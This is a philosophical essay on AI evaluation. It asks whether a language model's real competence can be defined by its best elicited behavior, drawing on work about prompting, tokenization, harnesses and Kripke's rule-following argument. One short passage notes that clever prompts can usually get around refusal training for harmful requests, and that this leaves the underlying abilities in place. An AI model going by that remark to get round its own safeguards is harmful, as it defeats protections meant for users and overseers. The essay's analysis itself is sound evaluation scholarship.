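# Can a language model's real competence be defined by its behavior under the best elicitation?

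## What elicitation is, and what a claim about a model's competence says

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people use it to answer questions, write code and do many other jobs that nobody explicitly programmed it to do. No specification lists its abilities, so evaluators have to find them by testing. But the same model can get a question right under one wording and wrong under another, or get it right only when it has room to write out its working.

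*Elicitation* is whatever an evaluator does to get a model to show an ability, from rewording a question to giving the model extra training. Many evaluators treat the best result they can elicit as the most accurate measure of the model, because a poor test may miss an ability the model has. This practice suggests defining a model's real competence as its behavior under the best elicitation. Whether that definition works depends on what goes into a test and what people mean when they call a model competent.

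### The parts of a test

A language model is built around a mathematical function that takes a list of *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words or digits, and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called the model's *weights*. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with this function and count everything around it as background conditions. They concede that this boundary is largely a convention, but they draw it there because evaluators vary the surroundings from test to test while the function stays the same.

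Harding and Sharadin also separate three things that people usually run together when they speak of "asking the model a question". Take a small sum. The question itself is the pair of numbers (23, 34). The input is the text that an evaluator makes from the pair. The success condition says what the output must be, here 57. One question can give rise to any number of inputs, for example:

- "What is 23 + 34?"
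- "12 + 15 = 27. 41 + 26 = 67. 23 + 34 ="
- "What is 23 + 34? Let's think step by step, then state the final answer."

The question and the success condition are the same in all three, but the *prompt*, the text that the evaluator gives the model, differs. The second prompt includes worked examples (few-shot prompting), and the third includes a request for reasoning before the answer.

The first prompt, the bare question, involves choices just as the other two do. Someone chose English, digits rather than words, and a plus sign, and a model may do better or worse if any of these changes. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), which compared prompting strategies on reasoning problems, nevertheless describes the bare question as a measure of a model's "native" capability. Worked examples, for their part, do not always help. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of how well language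 models analyze spectral data from condensed-matter physics, used them so that scores would depend less on the evaluator's skill at writing prompts. In preliminary runs, some models copied the answers from the examples instead of working out the new one. The researchers then made sure that no example shared its answer with the test question, so that copying could not raise the score by accident.

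Before the function can process any of these inputs, a *tokenizer* cuts the text into tokens, and different tokenizers split numbers differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-source GPT models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. These latter tokenizers must break a longer number into groups, starting from the left or the right. Grouping 1000000 from the left gives 100, 000, 0, while grouping it from the right gives 1, 000, 000. Only grouping from the right keeps thousands lined up with thousands when the two numbers in a sum have different lengths.

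*Tokenization counts* (2024) compared grouping digits from the left and from the right in tests that included OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and found accuracy up to 20% higher with grouping from the right. Most of GPT-3.5's lost accuracy came from one oddly regular error pattern, and the researchers could make up for the tokenizer's worse grouping by prompting the model to first repeat the numbers in the better one. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) later improved ten-digit addition and subtraction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, by regrouping the digits at test time, also without changing the model's weights.

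*Chain-of-thought* is the working that a model writes out before its answer. As Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, a model that must answer directly has only one pass through the function, and theoretical results show that many problems with sequential steps cannot be solved in one pass. Each token of working adds another pass, with the earlier working available as input, so the working does more than display reasoning that has already happened. Some newer models are specially trained to produce such working, and an evaluator can limit how many tokens of it they write. Raising the limit can let a model solve a problem it previously failed.

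The function returns a score for each token, and a step called *decoding* then picks one. Decoding usually starts by converting the scores into probabilities. A token *i* with score z_i gets probability exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens *j*, where T is the *temperature*. Suppose that after "23 + 34 =" the token "57" scores 2, the token "47" scores 1, and all other tokens score low enough to ignore. The model then outputs 57 about 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, 73% at temperature 1, and 62% at temperature 2. An evaluator who always takes the top-scoring token gets 57 every time, and one who draws a hundred answers at temperature 1 and keeps the most common gets it almost every time. An evaluator could therefore report anything from 62% to 100% for the same input and weights.

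Many current tests also place the model inside a *harness*, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. The harness builds prompts, processes answers, keeps track of state, calls outside tools, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. It can therefore be unclear whose ability a test measures. The paper reports that explicit reasoning and verification steps around the model turned failed coordination into reasonable play in the cooperative card game Hanabi. That improvement could be credited to the model, or only to the model and harness together. Similarly, a harness that passes 23 + 34 to a calculator will return 57 whether or not the model can add.

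A model's performance also depends on how familiar the input is. An *in-distribution input* is of a kind that was common in the model's training data. van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, by now an old model, decoded text in a simple code correctly in 51% of cases when the solution was a likely sentence and in 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the code was equally simple in both. Models trained for long reasoning do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) found that scores for addition were near the ceiling at the lengths covered in training and collapsed beyond them. They then tried six remedies from the literature. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some by a good deal, but none removed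 the collapse.

How familiar a task is to a model depends on both the question and the conditions under which it is asked. Adding two forty-digit numbers is a different question from 23 + 34, whereas "XXIII plus XXXIV" is the same question in an unusual notation. An evaluator who writes it in digits has chosen a more favorable condition.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, fits the scheme badly. Evaluators do use it for elicitation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it can bring out capabilities that direct questioning misses, and describes training GPT-4o on 72 records of how the study's two best performers had researched questions. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so on Harding and Sharadin's division it produces a second model, whose success is at most indirect evidence about the first.

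### Competence and performance

The idea that a system may be able to do more than it shows comes from linguistics. In the 1960s Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence from their performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as the speaker's idealized knowledge of the grammar, and performance as the constrained way that knowledge appears in actual use. People who know their language still lose track of long sentences or make mistakes when distracted, and linguists don't conclude that they lack the grammar. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of an anxious student who fails a test on material she knows and a student who passes by cheating on material he doesn't know. Performance can therefore understate or overstate competence, and they complain that researchers who study language models usually watch only for undeserved success.

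A single wrong answer from a language model can have trivial causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and trouble parsing the answer. If the model writes "fifty-seven" and the scoring script searches for "57", the log records a failure at addition. These are what Millière and Rathkopf call *auxiliary factors*, things outside the competence under test that can make a model fail.

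Opinions differ on where to look for a model's competence, if it has any. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reports a debate over whether the distinction between competence and performance is of any use for AI models. The paper suggests that if researchers draw the distinction, they should look for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and for performance in its replies to prompts. To test grammar, for example, an evaluator can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or check whether it gives "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which the second method often gave better results. They agree with the experimenters that it is more valid, because a model can track grammar without being good at answering questions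 about it.

Under the proposal, an evaluator testing arithmetic still has to choose the string in which to measure the probability of 57. The string could be "23 + 34 = 57" or "the sum of 23 and 34 is 57", and the model may rank the rival answers differently in the two.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a normative standard of success on a task "under ideal conditions", without reference to strings or to human-style knowledge. Performance is how closely the system's behavior matches that standard. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop* instead treats capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured evaluation conditions. These definitions classify a model differently if it adds correctly with only one prompt in ten. Under the first, the successful prompt may have come close to ideal conditions and the nine failures are noise, while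 under the second the failures are a large part of the pattern. Defining competence by the best elicitation relies on the first definition.

### Capability claims and competence claims

"Competence" and "capability" are often used as synonyms. Harding and Sharadin use them that way, and analyse an ability as what a model would reliably do if it "tried". The argument over best elicitation, however, requires two separate notions.

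A *capability claim* is a claim that a model can meet a stated standard on a stated kind of task. Examples are "This model, with a chain-of-thought prompt, gets at least 95% of two-digit sums right" and "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam." The person who makes the claim supplies a *standard of correctness*, a rule that determines which answer to each question counts as right. Evaluators can check such claims by running the test. For the addition claim, they could try every case, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers.

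A *competence claim* is about what the model itself knows, or which rule it follows, and it applies even to cases nobody has tested. "This model knows how to add" is a competence claim. It covers pairs of forty-digit numbers that no one has ever written down, and it rules out the possibility that the model follows some other rule that happens to agree with addition on the test. One such rule is *carryless addition*, which adds digit by digit and drops every carry. It gives 28 for 19 + 19, but it matches ordinary addition when there is no carry, as in 23 + 34 = 57. This is the case for 1,980 of the 8,100 two-digit pairs. A perfect score on those 1,980 pairs supports the capability claim for sums without carries, but it doesn't show which of the two rules the model follows.

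Wider tests would quickly reveal carryless addition, since one sum with a carry is enough, but they would not solve the problem in general. Barman and colleagues hold that success on any fixed set of cases, including unfamiliar ones, does not by itself establish that a model has acquired the rule. They draw on Saul Kripke's argument that a finite history of use never settles which rule someone follows. Their own results give this concern some practical support, because the models they tested seemed to add competently until the numbers got longer.

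The best elicitation, then, is the set of conditions, among those allowed, under which a model scores highest on a given standard. Some conditions have to be ruled out because some prompts make success worthless, as in Harding and Sharadin's example, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The reference to a standard is harmless in a capability claim, which includes a standard anyway. But a competence claim is supposed to be about the model, and it is less clear why it should depend on an evaluator's standard.

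We can often describe good test conditions for people without knowing the right answers. A quiet room and a night's sleep help the anxious student whatever the answers on her exam are. With a language model, the usual procedure is to try many prompts and settings and keep whichever does best against an *answer key*, a list of answers already marked as correct. In the example above, always taking the top-scoring token was the most favorable setting because the correct answer, "57", had the top score. If "47" had scored 2 and "57" had scored 1, the same setting would have failed every time, and temperature 2, which picks the lower-scoring token in 38% of draws, would have looked more favorable. We can't tell from the scores alone which setting is favorable. This leaves open whether anyone can describe favorable conditions for a language model without first specifying which answers are right.

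## The view that competence is what a model does at its best

Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the room is dark or something distracts him, he makes mistakes. His ability doesn't change with the lighting, so his record in good light is much better evidence of it than his mistakes in the dark.

The same reasoning fits a language model, perhaps even better. Its weights are identical under every prompt, so a competence that belongs to the model can't depend on the prompt's wording. Suppose an evaluator gets different scores from ten prompts and wants one number to describe the model. The average is a poor choice because adding useless prompts would lower it. The highest score would change only if the evaluator added a better prompt.

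Success is also stronger evidence of competence than failure is of incompetence. A model that can add may still fail at 23 + 34 because the scoring script is too strict or because the model had no room to work through the steps. But a model is unlikely to get thousands of different sums right by accident. The obvious explanation for reliable success is that the model can add.

### Failures that come from the test

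Developmental psychologists reason this way about infants. Babies drop their favorite toys without apparent concern, which could mean that they don't know unsupported objects fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. To test their knowledge without relying on hand control, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared measurably longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, which revealed knowledge that their ordinary behavior had hidden.

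In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers who compare machines with people should take the same care. At the time, image classifiers (programs that label pictures) were making bizarre errors, and many researchers took these errors to show that the programs process images very differently from people. Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for the different constraints on people and machines. He described three ways to make a comparison species-fair, each drawn from an experiment that had changed how researchers interpreted a machine's failure.

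Researchers can impose human limits on a machine. Changes to a photograph of a cat that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier label it a dog. Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that would still fool the classifiers. The cats in the altered photographs had visibly doglike features, and people who saw the photographs only briefly also called the cats dogs.

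Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. Classifiers confidently labeled certain patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle". A person would never volunteer that answer, but classifiers have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, their choices matched the classifiers' more often than chance.

Finally, a comparison can give people and machines their own versions of the task. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognize an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. The accuracy of classifiers declined gradually, but both groups had seen patches from tests on people. When Funke and colleagues used patches from tests on machines, the machines' accuracy dropped just as sharply.

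Firestone accepts that some failures are evidence of a missing competence. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers never talk, possibly because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone compares him to nine image networks that Kim and colleagues trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, which people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone could find no constraint that would explain the failure, since the task had only two possible answers and ducklings and insects manage similar ones. He grants that some other test might conceivably reveal the ability. An evaluator who accepts his approach can establish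 a competence with one good test, but can only show that its absence is more likely, by ruling out other explanations for failure one at a time.

### Auxiliary factors in language models

Firestone was writing mostly about vision. Millière and Rathkopf make the corresponding argument for language models, and they call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model that fails always lacks the competence. They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor.

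An *auxiliary task demand* is something extra a model has to do to show the ability under test. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet. Scores dropped, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting letters, which the models couldn't do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to track positions, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet as they do.

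Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the drop. They call a demand genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. The dispute over letter puzzles is hard to settle because the two sides disagree about whether counting is independent of the ability to draw analogies. Someone who thinks analogy includes working out relations in an unfamiliar ordering will regard the counting as part of the competence.

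A *test-time computational bottleneck* is a limit on how much computation a model may do before it answers. The usual example is a low cap on written reasoning, but Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that provides a cleaner one, because it can repeat its internal processing any number of times before it produces a word. One test item described someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ "were too big". After a few repetitions the model rated "jars" the more likely completion, and after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model wrote nothing in between, so the improvement can't have come from written reasoning.

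*Mechanistic interference* occurs when one process inside a model disrupts another that would have given the right answer. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. During training, the network formed a general method while it still held memorized answers, which interfered with its performance on new sums until later training removed them.

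This last example is a problem for defining competence by best elicitation. An evaluator can reword a prompt or raise a cap on reasoning, but the memorized answers were in the network's weights, and further training removed them. Before that, the network already had a general method for addition, but there may have been no test conditions that would have revealed it. Millière and Rathkopf count this as a competence hidden by interference. If competence is the best behavior a model shows under any allowed conditions, the network didn't have it yet.

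### Verdicts that a different test reversed

Much of the best-case view's appeal comes from cases in which researchers declared a model incompetent and a better test then contradicted them. One such dispute concerned nested sentences such as "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old", where the verb "are" must agree with "keys" despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did.

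Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people in these experiments had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He put a few worked examples in the prompt to make up for this. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on. The original comparison was therefore unfair, although a critic could still ask whether the models learned from the examples only what the task was or also how to do it.

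Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied the problem more systematically. They tested thirteen open models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, on two versions of each of four tasks. For number-pattern analogies and trick questions, the researchers either had the model produce an answer or compared the probabilities it gave to a few ready-made answers. For predicting the last word of a passage and judging grammar, they either asked the model a question about the text or measured the probability it gave to the text itself.

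When Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was more correct, two of the model families, Pythia and OLMo, scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences generally produced higher scores. An evaluator who had only asked would have concluded that the Pythia and OLMo models knew almost nothing about English grammar.

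Hu and Frank call the difference in performance between the two versions of a task the *demand gap*. They predicted it would be larger for weaker models, as it is for younger children. For most tasks they measured it in log odds, where an accuracy of x has log odds ln(x / (1 − x)). A model that scored 90% on the less demanding version and 75% on the more demanding one would have a gap of ln 9 − ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap shrank with model size for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), where a smaller p-value means chance is a less plausible explanation. They found no significant effect of model size for the trick questions. They also tested one OLMo model on analogies and word prediction at ten points during training, and in both tasks it performed well on the less demanding version earlier.

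Some of this gap would exist even if the weak models had no hidden ability. A model that guesses at random gets some multiple-choice questions right, but almost none when it has to produce the answer itself. One of the trick questions asks for the price of a coat when a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. On questions like this, the small models gave slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but far more to other answers. Multiple-choice scoring counts this as a success, which seems too lenient.

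The grammar result is better evidence, because guessing gives 50% in both versions, but its p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Hu and Frank also say they decided informally which version was less demanding. They acknowledge a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing among them, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately difficult.

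Research on grammar had already produced a more direct reversal. Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked three language models questions about sentences and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias toward "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, turned the same materials into pairs of sentences, compared the probabilities that models assigned to them, and reached the opposite conclusion.

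All of these models are old now, and most were small even for their time. Since the demand gap shrinks with size, the wording of a question probably hides less of what current models can do. But researchers have kept finding that a model's answers about its abilities are a poor guide to them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether a model's judgments about sentences reflect its internal knowledge of grammar, as linguists assume a human speaker's judgments do, and found that they do not. If that is right, asking a model about grammar and comparing the probabilities of sentences measure two different things, and a better-worded question may not make their results agree. Limits on written reasoning also still matter, as Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found on difficult mathematics and science problems.

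### The orthodox analysis

These reversals suggest a definition on which a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it does the task reliably. Harding and Sharadin call this the "orthodox analysis", after a similar account of human abilities in philosophy, and think people who build and test models already have it in mind.

The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will eventually answer 57 to 23 + 34 by chance, but it can't add. A single success therefore proves little, so the definition has to cover a range of questions.

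Their definition is in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. Let Q be the set of questions, A the set of allowed conditions and θ the success rate that counts as reliable, say 95%. For a model M under conditions B, the success rate is

R(M, B) = the average, over all questions q in Q, of the probability that M answers q correctly under B.

The orthodox analysis then says that

M can do the task if and only if the maximum of R(M, B), over all B in A, is at least θ.

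The formula averages over questions before taking the maximum over conditions, and this order matters. Suppose a model answers only the first half of a test correctly with one prompt, and only the second half with another. Each prompt has a success rate of 50%, so the maximum is 50% and the model fails. If an evaluator could choose the better prompt for each question, the same model would score 100%, but the evaluator would be contributing knowledge of which prompt suits which question.

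Even with the right order, the definition is too permissive. Harding and Sharadin's counterexample is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that replies "57" has given the correct answer, but it has only repeated a number. This prompt alone poses little problem for the definition, because always answering 57 is correct for just 38 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any procedure that turns questions into inputs. One such procedure adds the two numbers, writes "Whatever I ask, output" followed by the sum, and then asks the question. A model that can copy would answer every sum correctly, so it would count as able to add under the definition, even though the procedure had done all the adding.

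Harding and Sharadin give real cases with the same structure, where the mistake is easier to make. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues (2019) showed that three crude rules could explain most of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. GPT-4 did well on a standard set of questions about cause and effect, but researchers then found that it had largely memorized the set. In both cases the model reliably gave the right answers under ordinary conditions without having the ability the test was supposed to measure.

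### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin repair the definition with their *conditional analysis of model abilities*. On this analysis, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, its output is reliably correct across the questions whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand for this directedness, without claiming that a model has intentions or a will. In the earlier formula, the success rate now covers only the outputs that count as attempts. The formula still takes the maximum over conditions, so it still defines ability by best performance.

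They propose a two-part test for whether an output counts as an attempt. The output should change when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when the change doesn't matter. For example, replacing 23 with 24 in "What is 23 + 34?" should change the answer, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should leave the answer at 57.

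The prompt that dictates 57 fails the first part of the test, because the model will still answer 57 when the question becomes 24 + 34. The evaluator has to change only the question in the finished prompt. Running the new question through the cheating procedure instead would produce "output 58", so the answer would change as it should and the trick would go unnoticed. Another of their examples is a prompt to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question is. If the model happens to answer 57, the second part of the test exposes the trick, since the answer will probably change when the evaluator replaces "+" with "plus".

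The whole evaluation then has five steps.

1. Decide what will count as a question and as a success, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn every question into an input, and record the model's output.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to check whether each output is directed at the task, and throw away those that are not.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it doesn't.

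Step 4 can change the result substantially. Suppose a model is given 1,000 sums, refuses or changes the subject on 400 of them, and answers 590 of the other 600 correctly. Its overall success rate is 59%, well below a 95% threshold, but it succeeds on 98% of its attempts. Counting only the attempts seems right for a model that can add but often doesn't attempt the sums. The result would be much less convincing if the model had attempted only ten sums and got all ten right. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the result becomes less trustworthy the more outputs the evaluator discards.

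The distinction between trying and succeeding also lets them explain why different prompts help. Lucky accidents aside, the chance of a correct answer is the chance that the model attempts the task multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think worked examples mainly make an attempt more likely. A model that reads a few solved sums before 23 + 34 can pick up from the pattern that the task is addition rather than, say, writing more exercises. A request for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed, but doesn't tell the model which task it faces.

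This is an interpretation of familiar effects, and the division is probably less clean in practice. In *CME-SpectrumBench*, examples drew some models away from the task, and they copied answers from the examples instead. But the account explains why the same prompt can help one model and do nothing for another, since a model that already attempts the task has little to gain from examples.

For the same reason, Harding and Sharadin reject the idea that a fair comparison between two models uses the same prompt for both. Liang and colleagues deliberately used shared prompts in HELM, a large evaluation framework they published in 2022, and avoided what they called "model-specific incantations". Harding and Sharadin reply that a shared prompt may hold back one model more than the other, just as Firestone's shared image patches held back the machines. They would compare the models with each under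 the conditions that suit it best. To exclude prompts that give the answer away, they rely on the requirement that the model be trying to do the task.

### The limits that Harding and Sharadin concede

The conditional analysis has trouble with models that never try a task. Developers often train chatbots on human preferences so that they refuse harmful requests, and clever prompts can usually get around this training. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training leaves most abilities in place and makes the model less likely to use them. But they admit that if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, most people would say it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

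Philosophers face a similar problem with human abilities. Someone may be able to dance but flail about when she tries to, because trying makes her nervous. The usual amendment is to count her as able to dance if there is something else she could try that would result in her dancing. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt this amendment if they had to.

Harding and Sharadin's two-part test works only if the evaluator can find changes to the input that don't matter to the task. For translation there may not be any, because almost any change to a sentence changes how it should be translated. If an evaluator suspects that a model has memorized a question, nobody can say exactly how much rewording makes it a new one. The test also can't distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same behavior under all conditions. Their example is really understanding meaning versus only being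 sensitive to which words occur together. They accept that behavior never fully determines the best explanation of an output, and that an evaluator may have to look at the computation inside the model.

These gaps matter even in a case as simple as addition without carrying. A model that drops every carry answers 57 to 23 + 34, changes its answer to 58 when 23 becomes 24, and gives the same answer whether the prompt has "+" or "plus". It passes both parts of the test, so its output counts as an attempt at addition. In such cases, Harding and Sharadin advise looking for inputs on which the two activities give different results. One such input is 19 + 19, for which the model answers 28 instead of 38.

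But an attempt can fail, so 28 could be a failed attempt at addition or a successful attempt at something else. If it is a failed attempt, the model tries to add, often fails and therefore can't add. However, if the best explanation is the one that predicts the most outputs, then the best explanation is carryless addition, because it predicts all of them. In that case none of the outputs was an attempt at addition, so step 4 discards them all and leaves the evaluator no evidence about whether the model can add.

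## The objection that "best" already means "correct"

Since Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* in 1982, philosophers have asked whether a person who answers 28 to an addition problem has made a mistake or correctly followed some other rule. Many of them think that observing the person under the best conditions can't settle this, because only someone who already knows which rule the person follows can tell which conditions are best. If the same is true of language models, evaluators can't use the best elicitation to determine a model's real competence.

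### Plus and quus

Kripke took his argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings but didn't present it as a faithful report. He described it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the standard version. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "+" she has always meant *quaddition* rather than addition. Quaddition gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If the skeptic is right, the answer that fits what she has always meant is 5.

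Kripke agreed that this suggestion is crazy, but he asked which fact about the woman makes it false. Her past answers don't make it false, because they fit both functions. She might say that she learned a general rule for adding, but the skeptic can give the words of that rule an odd interpretation too. The skeptic even allows her a perfect memory and complete access to her own mind, and still concludes that there is no such fact.

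The most popular reply appeals to *dispositions*, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way in a certain situation. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, the woman may have been disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 before anyone asked, and her record of past sums doesn't include that disposition. According to the simplest dispositional theory, she means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum. The view that a model's competence is what it would do under the best elicitation closely resembles this theory.

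### The error problem

Kripke objected to dispositional theories on several grounds, including that no mortal has dispositions about numbers too long to read. The objection that bears most directly on elicitation concerns mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who regularly makes mistakes in carrying and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We would normally say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, and they match addition without carrying, then that is what she means and 28 is the right answer.

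Perhaps Smith would take back her answer of 28 if someone asked her to check it. A dispositional theory could then count only the answers a person would stand by. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, replies that some people would stand by wrong answers and others would take back right ones, so this can't define the right answer in general.

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, shows that the problem isn't limited to arithmetic. Someone who means horse by "horse" will still apply the word to a cow if the night is dark enough and the cow looks enough like a horse. On the simple theory, the word then means "horse or cow". Boghossian objects that this gets the word's meaning wrong and also makes mistakes impossible by definition, since anything a speaker is disposed to call a horse counts as one.

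The natural reply is that some dispositions don't count. Smith's answers when she is tired shouldn't affect what she means, nor should anyone's judgments about cows in the dark. Boghossian uses the name "property M" for whatever distinguishes the dispositions that do count. Every disposition to use a word correctly must have M, and no other disposition can have it. If only some of the correct dispositions had M, a theorist could find a few things the word applies to without knowing whether the list was complete. The theorist also has to describe M without mentioning what anyone means or believes, because the theory is supposed to explain meaning in other terms.

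### Boghossian's argument against optimal conditions

The usual proposal is that the relevant dispositions are those a person has in a certain type of situation. Boghossian cites Fred Dretske, who chose the situations in which the person first learned the word, and other philosophers who chose those in which the person's mind works as evolution shaped it to work. All such proposals need a set of conditions O for which the following is true of any person S, any thing x and any concept R:

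if O holds and S judges that x is R, then x is R.

Kripke briefly dismissed this idea, writing that "a little experimentation will reveal the futility of such an effort". Guardo explains the difficulty Kripke had in mind. If "ideal conditions" just means the conditions in which a person gives the right answer, then a theory that defines the right answer by ideal conditions is circular. This is the *optimality circularity*, in which a person must already know which answers are correct to call conditions optimal for meaning or knowledge. Guardo also notes that Kripke asserted without argument that no other description of the conditions exists. Boghossian made the same complaint in 1989 and tried to supply the missing argument.

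Boghossian argues that a theorist can't describe conditions that rule out error without using some notion of meaning or belief. His first argument is about objective properties such as shape. Whether something is square doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so there is no reason to expect any conditions under which thinking it square guarantees that it is. He concedes that this won't persuade anyone who doubts that properties are objective in this sense.

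His main argument is that what a person judges depends on what else the person believes. Suppose Neil is wide awake and sees a currawong, a black-and-white Australian bird, in good light, but thinks it is a magpie. He may believe that magpies look like that, that no other birds live nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. With the right beliefs, almost any sight can lead to almost any judgment, and the sets of beliefs that could connect them are endless.

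To rule out error, O would have to guarantee that Neil has none of these misleading beliefs, and no finite list could cover them all. The theorist could say "no belief that would lead Neil to take something else for a magpie", but this uses the notions of belief and magpie thoughts, which the theory was meant to explain. If the theorist could already say in purely physical terms which beliefs Neil has, a dispositional theory would be unnecessary.

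Boghossian presents this as the beginning of an argument. It works best for perception, where a false belief can easily make someone misidentify a bird. It is less obvious that a clear-headed adult's answer to 19 + 19 depends on an endless set of other beliefs, though some beliefs would change it. Smith might think that the carried 1 belongs to the next exercise, or that her teacher wants each column done separately. The argument also assumes that the conditions must make error impossible, which the best recent defense of dispositions denies.

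### Warren's normal conditions

In the title of Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), "Kripkenstein" is philosophers' nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke's book presents him. Warren relies on three notions that Guardo (2021) sets out clearly in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*.

- A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside a person is interfering with the general working of her mind. She isn't drunk or exhausted, for example, and there are no mind-altering chemicals in the air.
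- A disposition is *general* over a class of situations if the person gives the response in the overwhelming majority of them.
- An answer is *stable* if the person keeps coming back to it when she checks and rechecks.

On Warren's theory, a person means addition by "+" if her general disposition in normal situations is to answer stably with the sum.

This deals well with ordinary slips. Warren's example is a man who forgets to carry the 1 at the seventeenth step of a long sum. His answer is a mistake because in normal situations he has a stable, general disposition to carry at that step. This explanation doesn't define normal situations as those in which he gets the sum right. If someone asks why a lack of oxygen counts as interference when the presence of oxygen doesn't, Warren can point to the conditions in which human minds evolved. Warren has therefore described some favorable conditions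 without naming the function a person means, so it is too strong to say that nobody can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that his conditions are not sufficient. Suppose Jones is sober, rested and reliably answers with the sum. She may mean addition and be right, but she may instead mean one of infinitely many quaddition-like functions, in which case she is wrong whenever that function differs from addition. The encyclopedia argues that a description of normal conditions could exclude all these functions only by including that Jones means addition.

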